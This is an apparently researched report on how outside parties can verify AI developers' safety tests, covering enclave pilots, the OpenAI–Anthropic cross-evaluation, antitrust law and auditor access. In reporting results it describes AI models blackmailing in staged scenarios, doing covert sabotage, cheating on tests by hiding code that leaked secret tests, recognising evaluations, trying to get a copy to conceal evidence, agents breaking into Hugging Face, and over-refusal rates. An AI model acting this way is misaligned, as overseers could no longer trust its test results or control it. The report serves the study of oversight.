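The 2024 rehearsal separated these roles better, even though it had no secrets to protect. Microsoft provided the cloud, AMD and NVIDIA made the chips, and Microsoft and NVIDIA verified the attestation. None of the three owned the model or the questions. This arrangement would most reassure an evaluator, but to copy it, Google would have had to send Gemini's weights to another company's data centre. Trask and colleagues note that developers want to keep their weights within their own infrastructure.

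The verification problem is the easiest to fix. *Google Cloud expands confidential computing for AI workloads* (2026) reports that Intel's verification service is now generally available for Confidential Space, the Google Cloud product that the pilot used. Anyone who uses an Intel enclave already has to trust Intel, so using this service would remove Google from verification without adding another party to trust. Google's private functions are a bigger obstacle because Google would have to publish them, replace them or let an auditor read them.

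All the published details come from people who took part. *Double Blind Evals* has authors from Google, OpenMined, AVERI, MLCommons and the Singapore institute, and its lead author, Andrew Trask, lists both Google and OpenMined as affiliations. OpenMined also names Google among PySyft's early funders. The authors deserve credit for disclosing the weaknesses, but a security review by people outside the project would better show whether the questions were safe.

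### A test with no published score

Trask and colleagues give no scores, and they don't say how many prompts the evaluators used or how long the tests took. The pilot therefore provides no evidence about whether Flash-Lite is safe. It does show that two evaluators could put secret questions to a model with secret weights and get answers, which nobody had done before with a leading company's private model.

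The model was already public, however. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates the preview version to 17 June 2025, fourteen months before Google announced the pilot. Any customer could query the model, so Google had little to fear from AVERI's staff reading the answers. AVERI could also have sent some harmless prompts to both the enclave and the public service, and a large difference between the answers would have suggested that the models were different.

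The answers from A's unreleased model would show B's staff what the product can do before A has announced it, and there would be no public version for comparison. A could reduce the first problem by having an auditor, rather than B, read the answers. To address the second, A would need to commit to a hash of the weights, which an auditor can check when A releases the model. The report on the pilot contains no such hash for Flash-Lite, so an outsider can't match the file in the enclave with the one that customers use.

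A hash would have been useful for the test as well. The report labels the AILuminate prompts as version 1.0 and the definitions of hazards and violations as version 1.4. Both labels may be correct, since MLCommons could have updated its definitions without changing the reserve prompts. But anyone who wanted to repeat the test in a year would have to ask AVERI exactly which prompts and grading rules it used.

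Double-blind testing makes it harder for a developer to report only its best result. Google couldn't run AVERI's prompts without AVERI, which had the answers from every run. The public benefits only if the evaluator is free to publish, because a developer whose contract lets it block publication can still suppress a bad result.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could make it safer to test models with advanced hacking skills. They suggest that if such a model tried to alter its weights or its sandbox, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. But the kind of attestation they describe measures software only as it loads, so a model that altered a running program would go unnoticed unless something kept measuring the software throughout the test.

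### Comparing the two pilots

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, a public stand-in | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with private weights |
| Questions | Five public rows from CAMEL-bio | Unreleased prompts from MLCommons and the Singapore institute |
| Cloud company | Microsoft, which owned neither the model nor the questions | Google, which owned the model |
| Attestation verified by | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |
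| Code | Both sides could read all of it | Some of Google's code was neither inspected nor checked against the list |
| Who saw the answers | The researcher who proposed the test | The evaluators, but not Google |
| Time | 28 minutes 3 seconds, including 1 minute 11 seconds of machine time | Not reported |

It is hard to tell whether the process became less work between the two pilots. The 2026 report names legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing speed, but doesn't say how long they took. These steps almost certainly took longer than in 2024, since both sides now had something to lose.

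Participants in the 2024 pilot said the process showed them too much technical detail. They wanted something like the padlock a web browser shows for a secure connection, which people can rely on without examining the certificates behind it. Two years later, Trask and colleagues still describe such an indicator as a long-term goal. A designer whose research informed the 2024 pilot likewise concludes, in *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, that keeping the computation confidential is not the central challenge.

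Some of this work should shrink with repetition. If A tests every new model with the same evaluator, the two can reuse the contract and most of the code, and review only what has changed. An indicator like the browser padlock would be harder to justify, because browsers rely on a small number of organisations to vouch for websites under common rules, and AI testing has no equivalent yet. For now, somebody at B who understands the code will have to read it.

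### Measured overheads and tests that look inside

The reports on both pilots cite earlier work for their figure of less than 5 percent slowdown from an H100 enclave. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, measured the slowdown in a separate demonstration in 2026. It ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters and public weights, in an enclave with eight NVIDIA H200 chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma describe the results on the website of Tinfoil, the company that provided the enclave software.

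In ordinary use, the enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7 percent. The slowdown rose to 33.4 percent when Pour Demain attached vllm-lens, a tool from the UK institute that copies out a model's activations as it runs. A second set of measurements shows where the extra time went:

| | Without enclave | With enclave | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Recording switched off, no tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
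| Recording switched off, with the tool | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

A GPU needs hundreds of instructions from the main processor to produce one token. Normally the software records the sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction per token. The tool has to run its own code between the steps, so it can't use the recording. Enclaves encrypt the traffic between the two processors, which takes little time for one instruction but adds up over hundreds. Switching off the recording accounts for nearly all of the increase, whether or not the tool is running.

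Looking inside the model slowed the job much more than the enclave did. Even without an enclave, the job took about three and a half times as long with the tool as in ordinary use. Keeping the recording for the layers the evaluator isn't examining should recover some of that time, but Pour Demain has not tried this yet. Both slowdowns seem acceptable for a single safety test.

This demonstration goes further than Google's pilot, in which AVERI and the Singapore institute could send prompts and read answers. Pour Demain's design also lets an evaluator record activations, steer the model and trace how its answers depend on the input, which might reveal problems that prompts miss. Activations can reveal more about the weights than answers do, so the design restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave. The demonstration used GLM-5.1, whose weights are public, so it didn't test this protection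 on weights that a developer needed to keep secret.

Hospitals have a similar problem, but with patient records instead of secret questions. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that, in August 2026, Google Cloud and MLCommons launched a version of MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI, that runs in Google's enclaves and exposes neither the records nor the model's code. This arrangement avoids the main weakness of the Gemini pilot when neither the model nor the records belong to Google.

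The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also has an agreement with OpenMined to use PySyft in AI evaluations, but it chose a more traditional arrangement for a programme it launched in July 2026. Companies submit models, other organisations submit test data, and NIST runs the tests in its own closed environment, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. NIST promises to keep the data out of model training. The first tests cover models that handle both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

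In such a programme, A and B wouldn't have to approve each other's code or agree on a cloud company, but both would have to trust NIST with what they submit. Many developers might accept that for a test of genomics skills. A company with an unreleased model has more to lose, since its weights would be on a machine it doesn't control, protected only by NIST's security.

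## When rival developers tested each other's models

None of the evaluators in those two pilots competed with the developer. But in the summer of 2025, rivals OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. They used ordinary interface access, without enclaves or proofs, and published their findings on the same day in August.

### What the two companies did

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the work, which took place in June and early July. OpenAI (2025) describes the other half. Each company relaxed some filters around its models that would have blocked the other's test prompts, but left the models' safety training in place.

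| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Main methods | Long conversations with an AI posing as a user, staged dilemmas, secret sabotage tasks | Conflicting instructions, disguised harmful requests, factual questions, staged temptations to cheat |
| Could the tester read the model's private reasoning? | No | Yes |

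In most of Anthropic's tests, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals played the user. It invented situations from 250 short instructions and held about 1,250 conversations with each model being tested. Another copy of Claude scored the transcripts, usually without being told which model it was scoring.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst on misuse. They gave simulated users detailed help with bombs, drugs and terrorist attacks, often after a simple direct request. OpenAI's o3, which reasons privately before it answers, matched or beat Anthropic's best models on most of these tests. It refused harmless requests in about 4 percent of conversations, compared with less than 1 percent for Sonnet 4. In staged scenarios where a model could blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9 percent of runs and o4-mini in 1 percent.

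OpenAI found that the Claude models were the best of the six at obeying their operator's instructions when a user challenged those instructions. They did less well at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while o3 answered far more often and made more mistakes. OpenAI also ran 13 staged tasks 100 times each to see whether the models would cheat or lie about it, and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

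All six models are now long out of date, so the scores matter less than how the companies arrived at them.

### What the testers could not see or misread

Anthropic had to leave out every test that relies on reading a model's private reasoning. OpenAI could read Opus 4's reasoning and quoted it at length, but found it hard to interpret. When o3 was about to lie, its reasoning usually included an explicit statement of this, while Opus 4's often contained no such language. Two companies can therefore exchange "interface access" on apparently equal terms and still see very different amounts of each other's models.

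Anthropic built its test software for Claude, and OpenAI's models struggled with it. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6 percent of conversations, typically by announcing that they would use a tool and then stopping. The results are therefore hardest to interpret in the tests that relied most on tools, such as those for deception and self-preservation. Anthropic used different software for SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one. That software used each company's built-in support for tools, but it did not preserve the models' hidden reasoning from one step to the next. The Claude models succeeded much more often, which made OpenAI's look safer, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to this loss of reasoning. B would be at greater risk of making A's model look harmless by handling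 it clumsily, because A's model is unreleased, whereas Anthropic was testing products that anyone could practise on.

OpenAI's difficulties were mostly with scoring. It asked each model 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, and a program graded the answers. In one example, a landlord wants to keep out families with babies, old people and disabled people, and asks what to tell them instead. Sonnet 4 refused bluntly, and the program correctly counted this as resistance. Opus 4 explained which selection criteria are lawful and what the Fair Housing Act requires, and the program counted this as a failure. After checking many such cases by hand, OpenAI concluded that grading errors explained most of the apparent gap between Claude and its own reasoning models. It deserves credit for saying so, since the uncorrected scores made its products look better. Anthropic would have struggled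 to find the errors from the scores alone.

Some disagreements about scoring come from different rules rather than errors. OpenAI chose the 60 questions from areas that its policies prohibit. When it asked which tactics had been most effective for promoting racism "in the past", both Claude models described segregation laws and propaganda, and noted that understanding this history helps people to recognise it. OpenAI counted these answers as failures, but a history teacher might consider them acceptable. A and B would have to agree before the test on what counts as a dangerous answer. Otherwise, B's verdict might only show that A has different rules.

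The origin of the tests also affected the results, sometimes in the rival's favour. OpenAI's staff had found the prompts for one instruction test by attacking particular OpenAI models, then used the same prompts on Claude, so OpenAI expected Claude to do well. OpenAI had also developed most of its cheating tasks against its own smaller models, and Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios around known faults in Claude. Companies get good at finding the faults they have already seen in their own models, so B might miss the worst weakness in A's filter even if it wanted to find it.

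### What changed, and what the exercise verified

OpenAI wanted common test software to make future rounds easier, and planned to improve its automatic graders. It also pointed to progress on misuse and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) in GPT-5. Anthropic reported similar progress in Claude Opus 4.1, and had changed its standing instructions to Claude to reduce sycophancy. It is hard to credit the exercise with much of this, since GPT-5 came out before the two reports did and OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing priorities. The exercise more clearly benefited the tests themselves, because both companies found weaknesses in their own methods.

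Anthropic expected such exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing. They take a lot of organising, and testers often need experience with the other company's models. Anthropic thought publishing tests for everyone to use would scale better. That seems right for tests of sycophancy, but published weapons questions would soon be useless as a secret test and might help people trying to build weapons.

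The exercise easily established one of the five claims that a check may have to establish, because the tested models were already on sale. Each company knew which tests it had run, but had to trust that the interface was connected to the right model. Selective reporting was less of a risk than usual because the rival wrote the report, although the companies exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. It remained uncertain whether the tests were hard enough. Because the filters were relaxed, the results also did not describe the products most people used. If A switched off its filter for an exercise like this, B would learn nothing about that filter.

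OpenAI and Anthropic ran new tests on each other's models and did not set out to check results the other had already published. To verify a developer's published result, a rival would need the original prompts and scoring rule, as well as evidence of which version of the model was tested. OpenAI said that Anthropic's results for OpenAI's reasoning models resembled its own internal findings, but readers have only OpenAI's word for those findings. New tests are probably better than checks of published results at finding faults the developer missed, but they are much worse at showing whether the developer reported its own tests honestly.

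### The agreement that they discussed in 2026

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had discussed a more formal arrangement. A summary by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, gives the terms, which came from one person with knowledge of the talks. Earlier in the year, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models through the interface. The proposed terms excluded unreleased models and barred each company from keeping the other's data. The source did not establish whether the companies had concluded the agreement, and neither company commented.

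Other outlets then gave conflicting accounts. Mint reported that the companies "are negotiating", as did Rai (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*. Two days later, Ehsan (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* quoted a podcast's summary that the deal had been "abandoned for unknown reasons".

The original report fits the second version better. Its headline is in the past tense, and its opening places the idea in the "recent past", before that summer's security incidents involving OpenAI's technology. Most likely, talks in the first half of 2026 came close to an agreement and then stalled. But the claim that somebody abandoned the deal is third-hand, and nobody has publicly explained why anyone would have. As far as is publicly known, by early December 2026 the companies had neither signed an agreement nor run a second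 round of tests.

Even if signed, the agreement would not have covered A's situation, because it left out unreleased models. It would mainly have added legal force to what the companies did in 2025. If B keeps its promise not to retain data, it can't train a model on A's answers, but it also has no evidence if A disputes a finding. B could solve this by giving an encrypted copy of each transcript to an auditor, publishing its hash, and deleting its own copy.

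### Why a competitor might play fair

Each company in a mutual exchange loses the benefit of future rounds if the other stops. Suppose an honest round of testing is worth 3 to each company, while abusing the access, for instance by training on the other's answers, is worth 5. If the victim always notices and ends the exchange, the abuser gets 5 once. If each round has a probability p of being followed by another, companies that both stay honest each get an average total of 3/(1 − p), which is more than 5 when p is above 0.4.

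Abuse is often hard to notice, however. If the victim notices it in a given round only with probability q, a company that cheats every time can expect 5/(1 − p(1 − q)). Honesty then pays only if

p > 2/(2 + 3q)

When the victim notices one abuse in ten, p has to be above 0.87. The payoffs are invented, but in general cooperation survives if both sides expect it to last and can detect cheating. Logs help with detection, so a strict ban on keeping data could make cooperation less stable. A company that expects to leave its competitor far behind next year also has little reason to protect the exchange.

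Such trust can be fragile. In 2025, shortly after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude and alleged that OpenAI had broken its terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes, according to iAfrica. The article does not establish whether the allegation was true. The two companies still published their reports, and Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, said he hoped joint testing would become a "regular practice". But safety testers and people studying a competitor's product use the same interface, and a developer can't easily tell them apart. A and B could use a separate account for the tests, with a fixed number of requests. They should also agree in advance how to report a test that A cuts short, because otherwise A could allege a breach to avoid a bad result.

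Ehsan raises a related worry about distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic's conversations alone would have produced about 26,000 replies from each OpenAI model. This adds little risk for a model already on sale, since a competitor willing to break the terms could buy as many replies through an ordinary account. The risk is real for an unreleased model, which is a good reason to have an auditor or an enclave handle the answers and give B only the score.

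B also benefits if A looks dangerous. It could choose unfair tests, publish the most alarming transcripts and keep quiet about similar faults in its own model. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported results that favoured the other, and Anthropic's scoring program usually had no information about whose model it was scoring. The companies also exchanged results before publication, which gave each a chance to correct mistakes. A and B could require B to run every test on its own model too and publish both results, as OpenAI and Anthropic largely did.

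The opposite danger, leniency, may be greater in the long run. If A and B will test each other again next year, each has a reason to be gentle this year. Ehsan warns that two dominant companies could certify each other, which would make it harder for smaller ones to compete without making anybody much safer. The 2025 reports were not especially gentle, since Anthropic described GPT-4.1 explaining how to weaponize anthrax. But OpenAI had a newer model to sell by the time they appeared, so the criticism probably hurt it less than it would have before a launch. An auditor with no model of its own would have no reason to trade leniency, and could rerun a sample of B's tests.

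Liability gives lawyers another reason for caution. Elon Musk, who proposed something similar, said the liability would be "enormous" if a company released a model after a competitor had raised a red flag. Ehsan argues that this makes voluntary testing unstable, because a company that stays out avoids creating evidence that could be used against it. This is a serious obstacle, but companies already run their own safety tests, which create similar evidence. A warning from B also gives A a chance to fix the filter before anyone gets hurt, which is the best defence against a lawsuit.

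### Where competition law draws the line

A March 2026 analysis in Lawfare argued that companies may avoid cooperating on safety merely because they think competition authorities might object. The International Center for Law & Economics cites it to suggest that such concerns may hold back joint work on unreleased models. This is plausible, but it is not evidence of why OpenAI and Anthropic limited their 2025 tests to released models. They had plenty of commercial reasons to do so.

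The law had become less clear. In December 2024 the US authorities withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. They didn't begin asking the public about a replacement until February 2026, according to the American Action Forum.

The antitrust debate intensified in September 2026, after AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the official response. But a coordinated slowdown is very different from a safety test. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis, finds broad agreement among current and former officials that existing law has room for safety cooperation, including joint testing. It finds that discussions of model capabilities, release dates and training investment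 carry much more legal risk. OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, also said that the company needed no exemption for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

Testing an unreleased model can reveal things that competitors should not discuss. If B tests A's model, B's staff would see what A's next product can do, and the date of the test would hint at its release date. Structured transparency reduces this problem because a competitor that learns only a block rate receives very little commercially sensitive information. The two companies should also avoid agreeing that neither will release a model until the other approves it, because that would be an agreement about release dates, even if both signed it purely for safety. A should receive B's result and then make its own decision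 about release.

This distinction also answers an objection from one of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), who cites a Supreme Court decision about professional engineers and doubts that US law allows safety benefits to make up for harm to competition. If the agreement covers only testing and leaves each company free to compete, there should be little harm to make up for.

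Most of those experts oppose an exemption, but many would welcome official guidance or a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice says whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks prefer legislation. Their bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Schnabel and Crane support it in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) as a way to stop legal uncertainty from deterring legitimate cooperation. The bill would probably cover a finding that A's filter lets through requests about pathogens, but perhaps not a test of whether A's model flatters its users. By September it had become part of the annual defence bill,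 though Claims Journal described the chances of any AI proposal passing in 2026 as slim.

A letter from the Department of Justice would be quicker to get, and A and B could describe their exact protocol in the request. A court might find the letter persuasive, but it would not stop private lawsuits. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new suit that accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow technological progress. A and B would be wise to keep a record showing that they discussed only the test.

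## What outside auditors with deep access have found

A and B could avoid some of these legal and technical difficulties by using an auditor that sells no model of its own. A would let the auditor explore its systems, and a contract would require the auditor to keep A's secrets. Unlike in a sealed test, the auditor may learn far more than one agreed fact, and A's only protection is the auditor's promise of secrecy.

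Such an auditor can test the model itself or examine tests that the developer has already run. OpenAI calls the first an independent evaluation and the second a methodology review (*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025). A methodology review is closer to what B wants, which is to check A's own claim about its filter.

### Seventeen recommendations for OpenAI

In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Someone could retrain such a model to help with biological weapons or hacking, so OpenAI tried this first. It fine-tuned the model (trained it further on selected material) to be as capable as possible in both areas, then checked whether it reached the danger level that OpenAI's safety policy calls "High". Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its method,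 including METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

METR (2025) received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a detailed description of the fine-tuning data, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, another OpenAI model that had been through the same process. It then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. OpenAI required recommendations to concern better elicitation or extra tests, bear on catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days. METR did not consider whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

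METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so a flaw in ProtocolQA could have decided whether a model counted as High. An earlier version did have a flaw that made models look better than they were. OpenAI corrected it and retested every model. It also added procedures with deliberate errors to the fine-tuning data so that the model could practise the skill ProtocolQA measures.

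An enclave would have signed the faulty ProtocolQA scores just as it would have signed the corrected ones. To find the fault, someone had to ask whether the test measured what OpenAI thought it did.

METR counts eight of the 17 recommendations as adopted by OpenAI, including five of the seven on elicitation and two of the six on extra tests. OpenAI counts nine overall, probably because it includes the sixth urgent item, which METR considers only partly addressed. METR had asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process", and later said that it has internal thresholds for biology and chemistry but did not share them.

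This gap matters because the verdict depends on the threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss model card reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the experiments and concluded that even robust fine-tuning did not bring the model to the High threshold. METR could judge how hard OpenAI had tried to make the model dangerous, but it couldn't see where OpenAI had set that threshold. If A's auditor reviews the filter test, it should insist on seeing the pass mark, preferably one that A fixed before the test.

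OpenAI also had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says its conclusions stayed the same, but it removed a reference to differences between the draft and published papers at the request of OpenAI, which treats drafts as confidential. The request may have been routine, but comparing drafts is one of the few ways an outsider might notice that a result has been dropped.

METR has done similar reviews for Anthropic, not all of them favourable. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, and found the evidence generally clear. In May, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used, and METR thought the sample size, the questions and their framing made it weak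 evidence. In an updated version of the review, METR notes that the report also relied on unpublished internal tests and monitoring, and that METR did not assess whether leaving them out was appropriate. The review shows that METR will criticise a company it depends on for access, but it covers only the quality of Anthropic's argument and does not establish how dangerous the models are.

### Three scores for one model

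METR also tests models itself. In June 2026 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through the interface. It had access to the final version and a "railfree" version, evidently without the usual safeguards, and could read the model's private reasoning. OpenAI gave METR a technical guide and answered questions about its internal practices.

METR tried to measure the model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task, judged by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. For example, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about a task's secret tests. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

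| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. In its independent evaluation, it still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

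If METR had run the same tasks in an enclave that released only a score, using code that accepted any passing submission, it would have received a validly signed figure above 270 hours and no sign of a problem. The two sides could add a cheating detector to the approved code, but someone would have to anticipate the tricks. A's filter is less likely to cheat in this way, but the model behind it might recognise a safety test and behave better than usual. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment.

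METR's case for deep access starts from the fact that this model misbehaved fairly openly. OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence, and OpenAI told METR about them. METR found this reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If the next model shows far less misbehaviour, training may have removed the fault or taught the model to avoid getting caught, and the test answers could look the same in both cases. METR argues that an ordinary test before release can't determine which happened, and that evaluators need deep access to the company's internal systems.

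OpenAI's experience a month later supports this. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a new model revealed kinds of failure that OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI then paused access to the model.

Deep access does not guarantee an answer, however, because an auditor with every log could still miss the important one. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated on OpenAI's premises for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

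### How much access, and how much confidence?

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates "deep access" into three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time.

With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the model's answers, sometimes including its reasoning. Grey-box access also lets them fine-tune the model and see some of its internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words. White-box access covers all the activations and gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output. The information a company shares can range from a list of safeguards to full transcripts of its own tests. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators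 of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

Charnock and colleagues combine the dimensions into three levels:

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | At least 20 business days | Large improvements in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Release decisions that depend on the result |

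More access on one dimension doesn't make up for too little on another. Evaluators who can only send prompts may never find a hidden trigger, even if they have read every document about the model, and documents don't help much if evaluators have no time to read them. Under this scheme, METR had generous black-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol. More time also has a drawback, because the company may keep changing the model during those 20 days, and the evaluators may finish testing a version that is never released.

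*Frontier AI Auditing* presents a scale of four AI Assurance Levels that describe how much confidence an audit justifies. The cost figures are loose estimates.

| Level | Length | Cost | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Careless practices and cherry-picked results | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
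| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and his co-authors thought only AAL-1 was immediately achievable. They expected AAL-2 by mid-2026 and were unsure whether the higher levels would be ready even in 2027.

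AAL-2 is the lowest level that would help B much. Auditors at AAL-1 take most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's tests, talk to staff in several departments, and use statistical comparisons to check that the model they examined is the one in use. AAL-4, the most ambitious form of deep access, would also require attested hardware and logs that nobody can secretly alter, so it depends on some of the same technology as a sealed test.

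The paper also warns of "abstraction errors", in which auditors correctly assess what they examined but draw the wrong conclusion about the company. A's filter might work perfectly on its public product while A's staff use an unfiltered version with access to more tools. Or A might start sending some customers' requests to a different model a week after the audit. A sealed test is especially prone to such errors because it covers only the files and settings loaded into the enclave.

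### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies should slow down, and pledged to let independent observers work inside his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise of "employee-like access" for outside evaluators, according to The Standard's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

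In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly if it thinks a removal was unjustified. These terms apply to the highest of three tiers. Evaluators at the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

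Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally withholds the architecture even at the highest access tier, because evaluators may also work for other companies. The six evaluators are also cut off from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. "Employee-level" access therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the auditor has seen everything.

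OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, talking to staff whom OpenAI selects |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run, with a second project still under discussion |
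| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

Transluce's task comes closest to checking A's filter test, because it concerns whether the developer's tests are good enough. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes all of this as only the first phase.

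Apollo has published its terms in the most detail. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not simply because it is unfavourable (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* summarises the conditions). If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This clause is useful because readers at least learn that something is missing.

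Critics found the agreements disappointing. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objected that OpenAI had the final say on too much.

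The critics are right that this falls short of employee-like access, but how much that matters depends on what the auditor is checking. To judge whether A's filter test was hard enough, an auditor needs the test, the model and a few people who understand them. To find out whether A left out an unfavourable result, an auditor could learn far more from internal messages than from any official document, since people are more likely to mention a failed run to a colleague than to write a report on it.

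Staff also have to feel free to talk to auditors. Before the agreements, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. Zvi writes that the ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, they may make the researchers' former colleagues more cautious with auditors.

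### What has come out so far

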